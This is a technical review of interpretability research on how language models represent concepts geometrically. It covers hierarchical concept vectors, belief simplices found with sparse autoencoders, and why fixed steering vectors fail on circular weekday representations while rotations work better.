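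The zero projection of joy words onto the sadness vector also agrees with the theory, which requires it of every word that isn't sad. Subtracting the sadness vector therefore makes sad words less likely without favouring joyful words over the rest. The critics are right that this makes "steering both ways impossible" with the sadness vector alone, but adding the vertex difference v_joy − v_sadness raises joy and lowers sadness, and subtracting it does the reverse.

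The most important new baseline is the shuffled control with separate 70% samples, in which only the real vectors stayed orthogonal.

A short calculation with plain averages shows why the shuffled vectors lost their orthogonality. Let the words be random, nearly perpendicular vectors of squared length d. The average p of a parent list of N words has p·p = d/N. If the child list lies inside the parent list, its average c also has c·p = d/N, so (c − p)·p = 0. With separate 70% draws from each list, the parent average covers only 0.7N words, and p·p rises to d/(0.7N). But c·p stays at d/N, because only about 70% of the child sample is also in the parent sample, so (c − p)·p is negative. The cosine between c − p and p is about −0.24 if the full child list is half as long as the parent list, and about −0.16 if it is a quarter as long. These values are close to the −0.2 that Park and colleagues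 call "highly nontrivial" in so many dimensions.

Real categories don't show this effect because their words have more in common than being on the same list. Two different samples of animal words have nearly the same average, so the number of words the samples share matters little.

Park's reply therefore successfully defends the hierarchy, and a further comparison supports it. In Gemma, the vectors for sibling categories such as mammal and bird have a substantial cosine, as they should if both contain the animal vector. Shuffling the unembeddings brings that cosine close to zero. If high dimension alone explained the geometry, the cosine would be close to zero without shuffling too. Words held out of the fit also support the individual corners, since they project to the right place only when the unembeddings are unshuffled.

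The reply does not establish the simplex as evidence for a categorical concept. Park offered no control for it, and described the contribution as a definition of vectors with lengths, from which polytopes follow. Nearly any four lists of words would produce a tetrahedron in a plot, so the evidence has to come from words outside the fit.

The same caution applies to the changes in log odds that Park and colleagues computed for contrasts such as plant to animal, because they fitted the contrast vectors to the full word lists. Suppose two lists each contain 100 randomly chosen words, whose whitened vectors are nearly perpendicular and have a squared length of 2,048, the average over the vocabulary. Adding a vector of length 1 that points from one list's average to the other's changes the log odds between their words by √(2 × 2,048/100), or about 6.4. With 500 words in each list, the change would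 be only 2.9. The change for the plant-to-animal vector was 5.13. Whether that is impressive depends on how long the lists were, and a control with shuffled words would have made this clear.

### A hierarchy from word counts

Park and colleagues derive their right angles from what a concept vector should do when someone adds it. Andres Nava and Matthieu Wyart, in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive nearly the same geometry from how often words appear near each other. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j occur together, and P_i P_j the probability expected by chance. They use the ratio

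M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½(P_ij + P_i P_j)],

which is positive when two words occur together more often than chance predicts. Word2vec, a method for learning word vectors from text, produces vectors whose dot products approximate M. Nava and Wyart found that M falls roughly exponentially, on average, with the number of steps between two words in WordNet. "Tree" and "plant", for instance, occur together more often than "tree" and "organism".

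Four words are enough to show how this produces right angles. Let the dot product of each word with itself be s, that of siblings (bird and fish, or flower and tree) be t, and that of an animal with a plant be u, where t is greater than u. The vector from fish to bird has a dot product with the plant-to-animal vector of

(bird − fish)·(bird + fish − flower − tree) = (s + t − 2u) − (t + s − 2u) = 0.

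This right angle follows from symmetry alone, because bird and fish have the same relations to all the other words. Because of the inequality between t and u, the vectors vary most between animals and plants, in proportion to s + t − 2u, and less between bird and fish, in proportion to s − t. Nava and Wyart prove that this order, from coarse to fine, holds in binary trees of any depth.

They sampled up to 5,000 small trees for each of many starting words in WordNet. The predicted order appeared in both word2vec vectors and Gemma-2B's unembeddings, far more clearly than when they shuffled the labels. It appeared in Gemma with or without whitening, which is evidence against whitening creating the hierarchy. They then repeated Park's test, with separate 70% draws, on vectors built only from the fitted exponential curve. The cosines between the parent and child-minus-parent vectors were again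 close to but not exactly zero, and they were far from zero with a random parent.

Park's control therefore distinguishes meaning from chance, but it can't show that the model's concepts are arranged to support the theory's operations. A model that had learned only which words occur together would also pass. Nava and Wyart's account is also limited, because their proofs apply to word2vec, not to transformer training, and their analysis leaves out ambiguous words.

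Where the geometry comes from doesn't matter for steering at the last layer, because dot products with the unembeddings determine the scores there. The unembeddings are much less informative about the inner layers. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* also notes that the method of Park and colleagues can't handle a concept that takes more than one token, such as "Babe Ruth". To find out whether a model uses a simplex internally, researchers have to look at its activations and intervene on them.

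### Simplices that store a belief

A simplex would be useful to a model that has to track something it can't observe directly. The standard example is a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits symbols with probabilities that depend on the current state. The best possible predictor of the next symbol keeps a probability for each hidden state, together called a belief, and updates the belief after every symbol.

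Suppose a process has three states, A, B and C. Each state emits its own letter 80% of the time and each of the other two letters 10% of the time. At each step, the process stays where it is with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other states with probability 0.05. An observer who starts with equal beliefs in the three states and sees the letter A updates to (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Allowing for a possible move changes this to (0.73, 0.135, 0.135), and then seeing the letter B gives about (0.375, 0.555, 0.07). Each belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. The three probabilities are the point's barycentric coordinates, the weights that express it as a weighted average of the corners.

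Shai and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences from such processes and found the beliefs laid out as simplices in the residual stream, as Levinson (2026) recounts in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*. In a simplex of this kind the interior has a meaning, which the animal simplex lacked because no category lies between mammal and bird. The interior is also where a model would spend most of its time, since it is seldom certain of the state. And the meaning is precise: with belief p, the probability of the next symbol y is

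P(y) = p_A P(y | A) + p_B P(y | B) + p_C P(y | C).

### The search in Gemma

Shai and colleagues knew the hidden states because they had built the process. Nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary English, so Levinson searched for simplices in Gemma-2-9B without them. The search used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. At layer 20, the set had 16,384 directions, or latents, with about 68 active on a typical token.

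Levinson first sorted the latents into clusters whose directions lie close to a shared low-dimensional subspace, once with 512 clusters and once with 768. For each candidate cluster, Levinson kept only that cluster's contribution to the activations and fitted simplices with two to seven corners, using AANet, a neural network that describes every point as a weighted average of a few extreme points. A cluster counted as a candidate simplex if the fitting error stopped falling steeply at three or more corners. Two corners were not enough because a simplex with two corners can't be told apart from an ordinary linear feature. Thirteen clusters qualified, eleven with three corners and two with four. In a trial on a small transformer trained on five known processes at once, the same procedure had recovered all five, with a mean R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.61.

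As a control, Levinson divided the latents into random groups with the same distribution of sizes. Only three random groups passed the geometric screening, which suggests that the thirteen clusters did not all arise by chance. The sizes matched imperfectly, however, because the three random groups that passed had 17, 47 and 51 latents, while the real clusters had between 4 and 26.

A simplex can also appear when the model stores no mixture. Several latents may each respond to a different part of the same subject, such as first-person and second-person writing, and together span a triangle. Levinson calls this a tiling artefact. If so, the best single latent should predict the next token as well as the barycentric coordinates do. Levinson took the 50 tokens whose log-probability varied most and predicted each one from the coordinates and from each latent separately, scoring the predictions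 on held-out data. Levinson ran the test separately on activations near the corners and in the interior, and considers the interior more informative because a specialised latent may do well near its own corner.

Three clusters passed near the corners and four passed in the interior. Two of these passed both tests, so five clusters passed at least one. According to Levinson's text and tabulated values, no random group passed either test, although one caption refers to a random group that passed in the interior. The margins were moderate. In the clearest case, cluster 181 of the 512-cluster run, the coordinates explained 61% of the variance near the corners, compared with 54% for the best latent.

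The p-values below 10⁻¹⁵ are weaker evidence than they appear. When all 50 tokens favour the coordinates, the test gives its smallest possible p-value, 1/2⁵⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶. This assumes that the 50 comparisons are independent, but they aren't, because they use the same activations and the probabilities of all tokens must sum to 1. The test also compares two or three free coordinates with a single latent. Two separate features that both carry information would outperform one latent without storing any belief, so the best pair of latents would be a fairer baseline. Levinson raises a similar possibility for cluster 181, whose 26 latents may combine several overlapping distinctions.

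### Steering towards a corner

The causal test required a description of each corner. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed descriptions, and another language model, Qwen-2.5-72B, tried to match unseen text to them. Eight of the thirteen clusters reached the required accuracy of 0.15 on at least two corners. For these eight, Levinson added a vector pointing towards a target corner, at one of three strengths and for one of three durations. Qwen then judged whether the continuation fitted the target's description, and its mean accuracy is the steering score. Levinson also steered the three random groups.

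| Cluster | Coordinates beat best latent near corners | Coordinates beat best latent in interior | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768_596 | yes | no | 0.419 |
| 512_22 | no | no | 0.356 |
| 768_210 | no | no | 0.336 |
| five other steered clusters | no | no | 0.118 to 0.289 |
| 512_181, 512_229 | yes | yes | not steered |
| 512_471, 512_504 | no | yes | not steered |
| 768_306 | no | no | not steered |
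| random group 512_138 | no | no | 0.358 |
| random group 768_310 | no | no | 0.272 |
| random group 512_345 | no | no | 0.150 |

All eight real clusters had positive scores, but the best of the three random groups scored higher than every real cluster except 768_596. That cluster's top score is weak evidence, because a real cluster would still rank first eight times in eleven if all eleven scores came from the same distribution.

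Levinson puts more weight on the fact that 768_596 is also the only cluster with both a significant barycentric advantage and a positive steering score. But the other four clusters that passed the barycentric test never reached the steering stage, because their corners lacked reliable descriptions, so they could not have met both conditions. Two of those four are the best candidates for a belief simplex, because only they passed the test both near the corners and in the interior.

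The details of 768_596 weaken the case further. Its corners seem to correspond to third-person, first-person and second-person writing, but Qwen recognised the second-person corner in only 7% of unsteered samples, and 8,258 of the 10,536 near-corner examples were closest to it. Levinson calls this corner a phantom vertex, probably a default state. The useful steering was between the third-person and first-person corners, with accuracies of 0.67 and 0.43 in the two directions. An edit between two corners follows a line, so an ordinary linear feature would explain it equally well. In the interior, where a belief simplex should be most informative, the coordinates explained none of the variance and the best latent explained 9%.

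Successful steering towards a corner shows only that the added vector makes the target text more likely. A single direction can also do that, as can a random group of latents that happens to include a relevant one, so successful steering doesn't show that the model uses a simplex.

An intervention in the interior would better distinguish the two explanations. Halfway between the mammal and bird ends of the earlier example, fish should stay at 9% if the model treats the point as a belief and averages the two predictions, but rise to 32% if the edit averages the logits. Levinson steered only towards corners, where both explanations predict the same outcome.

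## What adding a fixed vector does to a point on a curve

When weekdays lie on a ring, moving in a straight line from Monday to Thursday may miss Tuesday and Wednesday. A vector that works for one starting day may also be wrong for another.

An idealised example shows how large these errors can be. The seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0°, Tuesday at 51°, Wednesday at 103°, Thursday at 154°, Friday at 206°, Saturday at 257° and Sunday at 309°. In a real model, the ring has its own centre and the space has thousands of other dimensions, but an edit in the plane of the ring doesn't change those dimensions, so the arithmetic is the same.

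### From Monday to Thursday

The steering vector v = c_Thursday − c_Monday has coordinates (−1.90, 0.43) and length 1.95. Adding it at full strength moves Monday exactly to Thursday, whatever shape the days lie on.

The circle matters at intermediate strengths. At strength t, the edited point is

c_Monday + tv = (1 − t)c_Monday + t c_Thursday.

Wurgaft and colleagues used this straight path between centroids as their baseline in Llama 3.1 8B. At t = 1/2, the path passes through (0.05, 0.22), only 0.22 from the centre of the circle. The nearest days, Tuesday and Wednesday, are each 0.81 away, almost the distance between adjacent days (0.87).

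Tuesday and Wednesday also take up less of the straight path than of the arc. On the straight path, Monday remains the nearest day up to a strength of 0.36, and Thursday is the nearest from 0.64 onwards. Tuesday and Wednesday together get the remaining 29%, compared with 67% of the arc (103 of its 154 degrees). This fits the jumps between non-adjacent days that Wurgaft and colleagues saw in the model's output.

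The effect of the shorter radius on the output depends on how later layers use the activation. Suppose the model applies a softmax over the seven days, and each day's score is 5 times the dot product of the activation with that day's position. At Thursday, the softmax gives Thursday 76% and its two neighbours 12% each. Halfway along the arc from Monday to Thursday, Tuesday and Wednesday get 48% each. Halfway along the straight path, they get only 29% each, Monday and Thursday get 14% each, and the other three days share the rest. The angle determines which days are most likely, and a shorter radius spreads the probability more evenly across the days. The straight edit therefore makes the output less certain, although it was meant only to change the day.

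Even at full strength, adding v moves only the average Monday prompt exactly onto Thursday. If the model is less certain than usual on a Monday prompt, the activation might have radius 0.7 instead of 1. Adding v moves it to radius 1.28 and an angle of 160°, which represents an unusually certain Thursday. The radius grows because a fixed vector preserves the activation's offset from the average Monday. That offset points towards the centre at Monday but mostly away from it at Thursday, which is nearly on the opposite side of the circle. Rotating the activation around the centre would have kept its radius at 0.7.

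### The same vector on other days

The vector v takes Monday to Thursday. Adding it to each of the seven days tests whether it works as a general vector for "three days later", and gives the following results.

| Start | Three days later | Radius after the edit | Angle after the edit | Nearest day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Thursday | 1.00 | 154° | Thursday |
| Tuesday | Friday | 1.76 | 136° | Thursday |
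| Wednesday | Saturday | 2.55 | 146° | Thursday |
| Thursday | Sunday | 2.93 | 163° | Thursday |
| Friday | Monday | 2.80 | 180° | Thursday and Friday tie |
| Saturday | Tuesday | 2.19 | 194° | Friday |
| Sunday | Wednesday | 1.32 | 195° | Friday |

The edit is right only for Monday. Every other day also ends up near Thursday or Friday, because v moves every point in the same direction, 167°. v works better as a vector for "towards the later part of the week" than for "three days later". Testing only Monday prompts wouldn't reveal the difference.

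Averaging over starting days makes things worse, because the vectors cancel. The seven vectors for "three days later" are c_Thursday − c_Monday, c_Friday − c_Tuesday and so on through the week. Each day appears once as a destination and once as a start, so the sum is exactly zero. The same happens for a shift of any number of days, and on any closed loop, however irregular. With a finite set of prompts, the average would be a small noise vector, and rescaling it to a standard length for steering would only amplify the noise.

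On an open curve, the average step from one value to the next isn't zero. If nine values lie in order, the eight steps add up to the vector from the first value to the last, so the average step is an eighth of that vector. It summarizes the overall direction reasonably well, but it equals every individual step only if the values are evenly spaced along a straight line.

Increasing the strength doesn't move Monday past Thursday to Friday either. At strength 4/3, which would reach Friday if strength were proportional to days, the point has radius 1.64 and angle 159°. At strength 2 it has radius 2.93 and angle 163°. However large the strength becomes, the angle never passes 167°, and Friday is the nearest day only beyond 180°. Negative strengths stay nearest to Monday. A straight line meets a circle in at most two points, and this one meets it at Monday and Thursday, so it passes through no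 other day.

### How far a straight step leaves a curve

These errors shrink quickly as steps get shorter. Near any point, a smooth curve bends away from its tangent by about κx²/2 after a distance x. Here κ is the curvature, which for a circle is 1 divided by the radius. A straight step of length s between two points on the curve extends s/2 on either side of its midpoint, so the greatest gap between the step and the curve is about

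κs²/8.

Halving the step cuts the gap to a quarter. On the unit circle, a step of one day has length 0.87, and the rule gives a gap of 0.094, close to the true 0.099. For two days, it gives 0.31, while the true gap is 0.38. For three days, it gives 0.48, while the true gap is 0.78. That is too inaccurate to be a useful estimate, but still large enough to show that the step is too long.

Whether a gap matters depends partly on how widely ordinary activations scatter. If prompts about the same day typically lie a distance w on either side of the curve, an edit stays within the normal range as long as κs²/8 is less than w, or

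s < √(8w/κ).

With a scatter of 0.1 on the unit circle, steps of up to 0.89 qualify, which is just enough for a step of one day. With a scatter of 0.02, the limit is 0.40, less than half a day. For a real model, the relevant scatter is that in the direction of the gap, because activations may vary widely in other directions unrelated to the ring.

Reusing a vector at another starting point has a stricter limit. If the vector comes from a step of length s and is applied a distance D further along the curve, the curve has turned by an angle of about κD, and the edit misses by about κsD. When D is one step, the miss is about κs², or eight times the gap in the middle of the original step. For example, the vector from Monday to Tuesday causes little error between those two days, but adding it to Tuesday misses Wednesday by 0.75, which leaves Wednesday only narrowly the nearest day.

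A straight vector is therefore adequate if only the endpoint matters and every prompt starts from the value used to make the vector. It is also adequate for short steps near that value. For larger changes, several short vectors can replace one long one. Moving from Monday to Thursday through Tuesday and Wednesday, with a new vector for each step, keeps the point within 0.10 of the circle, while the direct route takes it as far as 0.78 away.

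### Where strength does add up

If a concept is straight, its curvature is zero and both errors disappear. A vector should then have the same effect from any starting point, and doubling its strength should double its effect. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this prediction in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They used concepts with two values, where a language model either answers like a given persona or doesn't.

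They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say various statements. Each persona, such as psychopathy, narcissism or moral nihilism, had 1,000 statements, and half of them called for "yes". Bigelow and colleagues pushed the model towards the persona in two ways. They put up to 128 questions with persona-like answers in the prompt, and they added a difference of means at one layer with strength m. They proposed that the two influences add in the log odds:

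log[P/(1 − P)] = am + b + γN^q.

P is the probability of an answer that matches the persona, N is the number of examples, and a, b, γ and q are constants fitted to the data. Each unit of strength adds a to the log odds, so the log odds change linearly with strength and the probability follows an S-shaped curve. If a were 1.5, each unit would multiply the odds by about 4.5, and an answer that starts at 10% would rise to 33% after one unit, 69% after two and 91% after three.

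The formula has no term that combines m with N, so it predicts that steering shifts the log odds by the same amount regardless of how close the model is to the persona after the examples. On the ring of days, by contrast, the effect of steering depends on the starting point. Across five personas, the formula's predictions for strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities. The correlations were similar in Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.1 70B. They cover all combinations of strength and number of examples, so they partly reflect the effect of the examples.

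In Llama 3.1 8B, the effect of steering was roughly linear for strengths between −1 and 1 and tapered off outside that range. The S-shaped curve held from −3 to 3 for psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, but only from −1.5 to 1.5 for the two nihilist personas. At much larger strengths, the share of persona-like answers went to 50%, even with many examples in the prompt. Bigelow and colleagues describe this as chance, but the answers need not have been random. Half the statements called for "yes", so a model that gave the same answer every time would also score 50%.

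The formula also describes averages over many prompts better than it describes individual prompts. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, it had no clear effect.

These results are good evidence that fixed vectors work on two-valued concepts, but they don't conflict with the calculations for the week. Bigelow and colleagues also tried a task with three sentiment labels, but they steered only between the ordinary use of the labels and a scrambled one, which is still a choice between two values. A linear response over a limited range also doesn't prove that the concept is straight, because by the small-step rule, a short stretch of a gentle curve would give nearly the same result.

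### Steering the mean of a number sequence

A concept with a continuous range of values gives a stricter test. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of comma-separated integers, such as "533,460,689,432", drawn from a normal distribution with a chosen mean and standard deviation. The model has a single token for every integer from 0 to 999, so its next-token probabilities form a complete prediction of the next number. After about 100 numbers, that prediction closely matched the distribution used to generate the list.

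Sarfati and colleagues collected activations at the commas, where the model predicts the next number. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations lay along a smooth, clearly curved line. They then kept the mean at 500, varied the standard deviation from 20 to 200, and found a second curve, which they describe as orthogonal to the first. Similar curves appeared in other models from the Llama, LFM and OLMo families.

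The steering test started with last-layer activations from lists with a mean of 300. The goal was to turn the prediction into a bell curve with a mean of 500 and the same standard deviation of 100. A straight edit added about half the difference between the centroids for 700 and 300. This raised the mean to 500 but made the prediction much wider than intended. A second edit moved the activations along a spline, a smooth curve fitted through the centroids for all nine means. This also raised the mean to 500, but the standard deviation stayed close to 100.

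This result is less obvious than it may look. The logarithm of a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ is, up to a constant,

μx/σ² − x²/(2σ²),

which is linear in μ. A straight path at the last layer averages the logits of its two ends, if we ignore the rescaling that the model applies just before it computes them. Averaging the logits of two perfect bell curves at 300 and 700 gives a perfect bell curve at 500, with no extra width. So the extra width can't come from the mathematics of bell curves alone.

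The tails may explain why predictions that look like bell curves at both ends can have a very wide prediction halfway between them. In a perfect bell curve centred on 300 with a standard deviation of 100, the number 700 is about 3,000 times less likely than the peak. Suppose instead that no integer's probability falls below 1/150 of the peak. The standard deviation at the two ends then rises only to about 112, but at the midpoint, where each end contributes half of every logit, it rises to about 220. Sarfati and colleagues did not test this explanation.

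They also tried steering with linear probes trained to recognise each of the nine means. The probes were 87% accurate in the first layer and 99% accurate in the last. But a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 worked less and less well on pairs further along the curve, as expected if the relevant direction keeps turning. Adding the difference between the probes for 700 and 300 again distorted the spread. A method that changed the probe direction gradually kept the spread nearly constant, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

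The vector that changes the mean may also depend on the standard deviation. Sarfati and colleagues tried to predict the centroid for any mean and standard deviation by starting at the centroid for mean 500 and standard deviation 100, then adding one displacement for the new mean and another for the new standard deviation. The predicted centroids did not match the measured ones. An edit fitted on lists with a standard deviation of 100 may therefore fail on lists with a standard deviation of 50, even if it follows the curve of means exactly.

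An independent reproduction in the same model confirmed the main steering result. The straight edit widened the prediction, and the path through the centroids largely preserved its spread. The reproduction also found the two curves of activations and showed that adding displacements failed to predict the centroids.

Two findings about the probes held up less well. Sarfati and colleagues reported that the probe for an intermediate mean could be closely predicted from its neighbours, but the agreement was much weaker in the reproduction, even with their released code. They also reported that the probes for different means span fewer dimensions in the last layer than in the layers just before it, but this drop disappeared in the reproduction when the probes were trained with another optimisation algorithm. Neither discrepancy affects steering along the centroids, which uses no probes. But the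 reproduction used the same task and the same small model, so it doesn't show that the advantage extends to other concepts. Sarfati and colleagues note that continuous quantities are harder to identify in ordinary language than in lists of numbers.

### Two meanings of "off-manifold"

Researchers often explain results like these by saying that a straight edit pushes the activation "off the manifold". This can mean that the edited activation is far from those the model normally produces, or that the edited model gives outputs it would never give without the edit. Either can be true without the other.

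Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under mild assumptions, adding a steering vector to an activation almost surely gives an activation that no prompt produces. In the strictest sense, then, every such edit is off-manifold, including the ones that work well. It is more useful to measure how far the activation lies from typical ones compared with their ordinary scatter, as in the small-step rule, than to ask whether it is on the manifold.

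For behaviour, Wurgaft and colleagues compare outputs instead of activations. They fit a curve through the model's unedited output distributions for the days of the week, which they call the behaviour manifold. For each edited output p, they find the nearest distribution q on that curve and compute

−log Σ √(p_i q_i),

where the sum runs over the seven days and a category for all other tokens. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less.

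An activation can be far from normal without affecting behaviour. If a later layer multiplies the activation by a matrix W, adding a vector δ with Wδ = 0 doesn't change the product, however long δ is. On the ring of days, if later layers used only the angle, the radius of 0.22 at the midpoint wouldn't matter. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call such departures harmless. They examined three common kinds of edit, including adding a mean difference, and found that each produced activations measurably different from natural ones. Such edits can still have high behavioural accuracy.

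An edit can also produce the right output through an unusual computation. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that classifies inputs of four numbers as A or B. The class A inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the class B inputs are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Each of the network's three units outputs zero unless its weighted sum of the inputs is positive, and the network answers A if any unit is active. Natural A inputs activate the first or second unit, and no natural input activates the third.

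The difference of means from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network now outputs A, as intended, but only because the third unit has become active. That unit plays no part in how the network processes natural inputs, so someone who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that the edit worked through the network's usual way of recognising A.

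Grant and colleagues then move the edited activation back into the convex hull of the A inputs, and the network no longer classifies it as A. They take this as confirmation that the original effect came from leaving the natural region. The example also shows that the average of normal activations can be abnormal. The centroid of the two A inputs is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which activates none of the three units, so the network doesn't classify it as A. This is a risk for any edit that aims at a centroid, though whether it matters for the weekday centroids in a real model is an empirical question.

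An unusual route may also do harm only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add another number, representing context, to their network, along with a third class, C. The edited activation gives A in most contexts, but it gives C when the context number is between 0.75 and 1, which no natural activation would do in that range. Testing the edit in a few contexts could easily miss this.

For the number sequences, the evidence that the straight edit moves activations off the curve is stronger than the evidence that it makes the model behave abnormally. At a mean of 500, the edit moved activations away from the curve for a standard deviation of 100 and made the prediction too wide. But the unedited model also makes wide predictions at a mean of 500 when the list has a standard deviation of 200. Its predictions widened too when Sarfati and colleagues switched a list from a mean of 300 to a mean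 of 700 after 1,000 numbers. The predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the prediction took about 300 more numbers to narrow again.

The model can therefore produce a wide prediction without an edit. The mean and standard deviation also don't determine the prediction's shape, since a single wide hump and two separate humps near 300 and 700 can have the same values. Showing that the straight edit produces outputs the model never gives on its own would require comparing the full edited prediction with the unedited predictions for lists of every standard deviation, including lists that switch partway.

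## Rotating a concept along a circle or a helix

A fixed vector moves every day of the week in the same direction, so the vector that takes Monday to Thursday is wrong for the other six days. A rotation about the centre of the ring moves each day in a different direction but by the same number of steps. The same rotation can therefore move any day three days later, and seven one-day rotations return it to where it started.

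### The rotation edit

Let the columns of Q be two perpendicular unit vectors that span the plane of the ring, and let μ be its centre. If a cycle has m values, moving k steps forward means turning by θ = 2πk/m. The edit is

h′ = h + Q(R − I)Qᵀ(h − μ),

where R is the 2 × 2 matrix that turns a point in the plane by θ. Qᵀ(h − μ) gives the activation's two coordinates in the plane, relative to the centre. R − I gives the displacement that the rotation would cause, and Q writes that displacement back. Everything perpendicular to the plane stays as it was.

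Suppose the activation for a prompt about Monday has coordinates (0.9, 0.3) in the plane of a ring of radius 1, where the average Monday is at (1, 0). The activation has a radius of 0.95 and lies 18° past the average Monday. Rotating it by 154°, or three days, moves it to (−0.94, 0.12). It still has a radius of 0.95 and now lies 18° past the average Thursday, which is at (−0.90, 0.43).

An edit can instead set the angle directly to the target, which is a form of subspace replacement. This moves the activation to (−0.90, 0.43) wherever it started. It erases the 18° offset, and also the original radius unless the edit measures and reuses it. If a text mentions Monday and Wednesday, a three-day rotation changes them to Thursday and Saturday, while setting the target angle changes both to Thursday.

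Real rings are somewhat irregular, so a 51° rotation meant to move one day forward can miss the next day by about 8°. Using the wrong centre is a more serious problem. If the edit rotates around μ but the ring's true centre is μ + δ, the edit also rotates δ, and the result misses by 2 sin(θ/2) times the length of δ. That factor is 0.87 for a one-day rotation and 1.95 for a three-day rotation.

### Writing a new day into the circle

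The main test of circular edits comes from Engels and colleagues, who set the angle directly to a target value. They used prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is" and edited the activation at the word "Monday". If the edit changes Monday to Friday, the model's answer should change from Wednesday to Sunday.

They first found the five principal components of the activations, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most across prompts. These form the rows of a matrix W. They then trained a circular probe, a 2 × 5 matrix P that maps the five coordinates as closely as possible to the day's position on a unit circle, (cos(2πj/7), sin(2πj/7)) for day j. To write in a target day t, they set the activation to

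h* = h̄ + WᵀP⁺(circle(t) − PWh̄),

where h̄ is the average activation over all the prompts and P⁺ is the pseudoinverse of P. Of all the changes within the five components that would give the probe the desired reading, the pseudoinverse picks the shortest. The published formula has h̄ in place of PWh̄ inside the brackets, but h̄ has thousands of coordinates and a point on the circle has two, so the subtraction makes sense only with the projected mean. With that reading, applying the probe to h* returns exactly circle(t).

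The right-hand side does not include the prompt's own activation h, so the edit replaces the whole activation with one of seven fixed points. Each point encodes the new day in two dimensions and matches the average activation over all prompts in every other dimension. Engels and colleagues did this because other parts of the activation might also encode the old day and interfere with the new one.

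Engels and colleagues paired each of the seven days with durations of one to seven days to make 49 prompts, and made 144 month prompts in the same way. Without any edit, Mistral 7B answered 31 of the weekday prompts and 125 of the month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. At each layer, they changed each prompt to each of the other six days or eleven months, for a total of 294 weekday edits and 1,584 month edits. They measured the logit of the original answer minus that of the new one, so a negative difference means the new answer had the higher logit.

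In the early layers, the circular edit worked almost as well as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the new day, so two dimensions are enough to specify which day the question is about in these models. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the final token, because changing the day at its original position is then too late.

The circular edit also usually did better than copying all five principal components from a prompt about the new day, even though the circle lies within those components. The two edits also differed outside the five components, where the five-component patch left the activation unchanged and the circular edit replaced it with an average. The patch probably did worse because those other dimensions still carried the old day.

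A further experiment used a plane that Engels and colleagues had found without training on day labels. They had grouped the directions of a sparse autoencoder by similarity, inspected about 2,000 of the clusters by eye, and found one in which the days formed a ring. Fitting a circular probe inside that plane at layer 8 of Mistral gave an average logit difference of −2.01, which corresponds to odds of about 7 to 1 in favour of the new answer. The ordinary circular probe gave −2.58, or about 13 to 1.

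The ordinary probe lost its advantage when the layer-8 probes were used at layer 6. Its difference there was 0.029, which is no effect, while the probe from the autoencoder's plane reached −2.32. Neighbouring layers usually have similar representations, so a direction that the model uses for days should still work two layers away. The ordinary probe apparently relied partly on patterns specific to layer 8.

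### Angle and radius

To find out how the model uses the plane, Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to points in the plane away from the circle. At layer 5 of Mistral, they tried 21 radii from 0 to 2 and 100 angles, and recorded the most likely answer at each point for durations of two to five days. They concluded from these maps that the model encodes the day in the angle.

The maps are weaker evidence for a continuous angle. If later layers score each day by a dot product, as in the worked example of Monday and Thursday, the highest-scoring day depends only on the angle. The map would then show seven wedges even if the model had only seven separate day directions and did not use the angles between them. Because the maps show only the top answer, they also hide any effect of the radius on the model's confidence.

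Gupta and colleagues found that the radius varies with how strongly a sentence favours one day over another. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied the balance between the two days. As the wording became more balanced, activations at the final full stop moved inwards along the line from the favoured day to the centre. At an even split, the average radius was 21 to 27% smaller than for wording that committed to one day, but the angular distance from the nearest day hardly changed. When the wording favoured the other day, most activations lay along that day's line instead.

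This is a reason to prefer rotation, which keeps the radius, over replacing the activation with a point at a standard radius. Changing the day in "perhaps on Monday" to Thursday should presumably give "perhaps on Thursday". But Gupta and colleagues only observed where the activations for these sentences lie. They didn't test whether shortening the radius makes the model treat a day as less certain.

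### From templates to ordinary text

Replacing everything outside the circle with an average loses little information when all the prompts come from one template. Apart from the day, the prompts differ only in the duration, which later tokens can still get from the word "two". In ordinary text, the activation at "Monday" may also hold information about a meeting that day, the person who cancelled it and the style of the document, all of which the edit would erase. The experiments therefore don't show that the edit can change a day in ordinary text without changing anything else, or that a rotation would work if the remaining dimensions kept their old values.

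Gupta and colleagues provide some evidence on edits that preserve the rest of the activation. They added the difference between two day centroids to the activation at the weekday token. On weekday arithmetic prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, about 70% of these edits produced the correct new answer up to layer 14, and none did by layer 22. This edit changes every dimension in which the two centroids differ, including those outside the plane of the ring. It also requires knowing the starting day, which a rotation doesn't.

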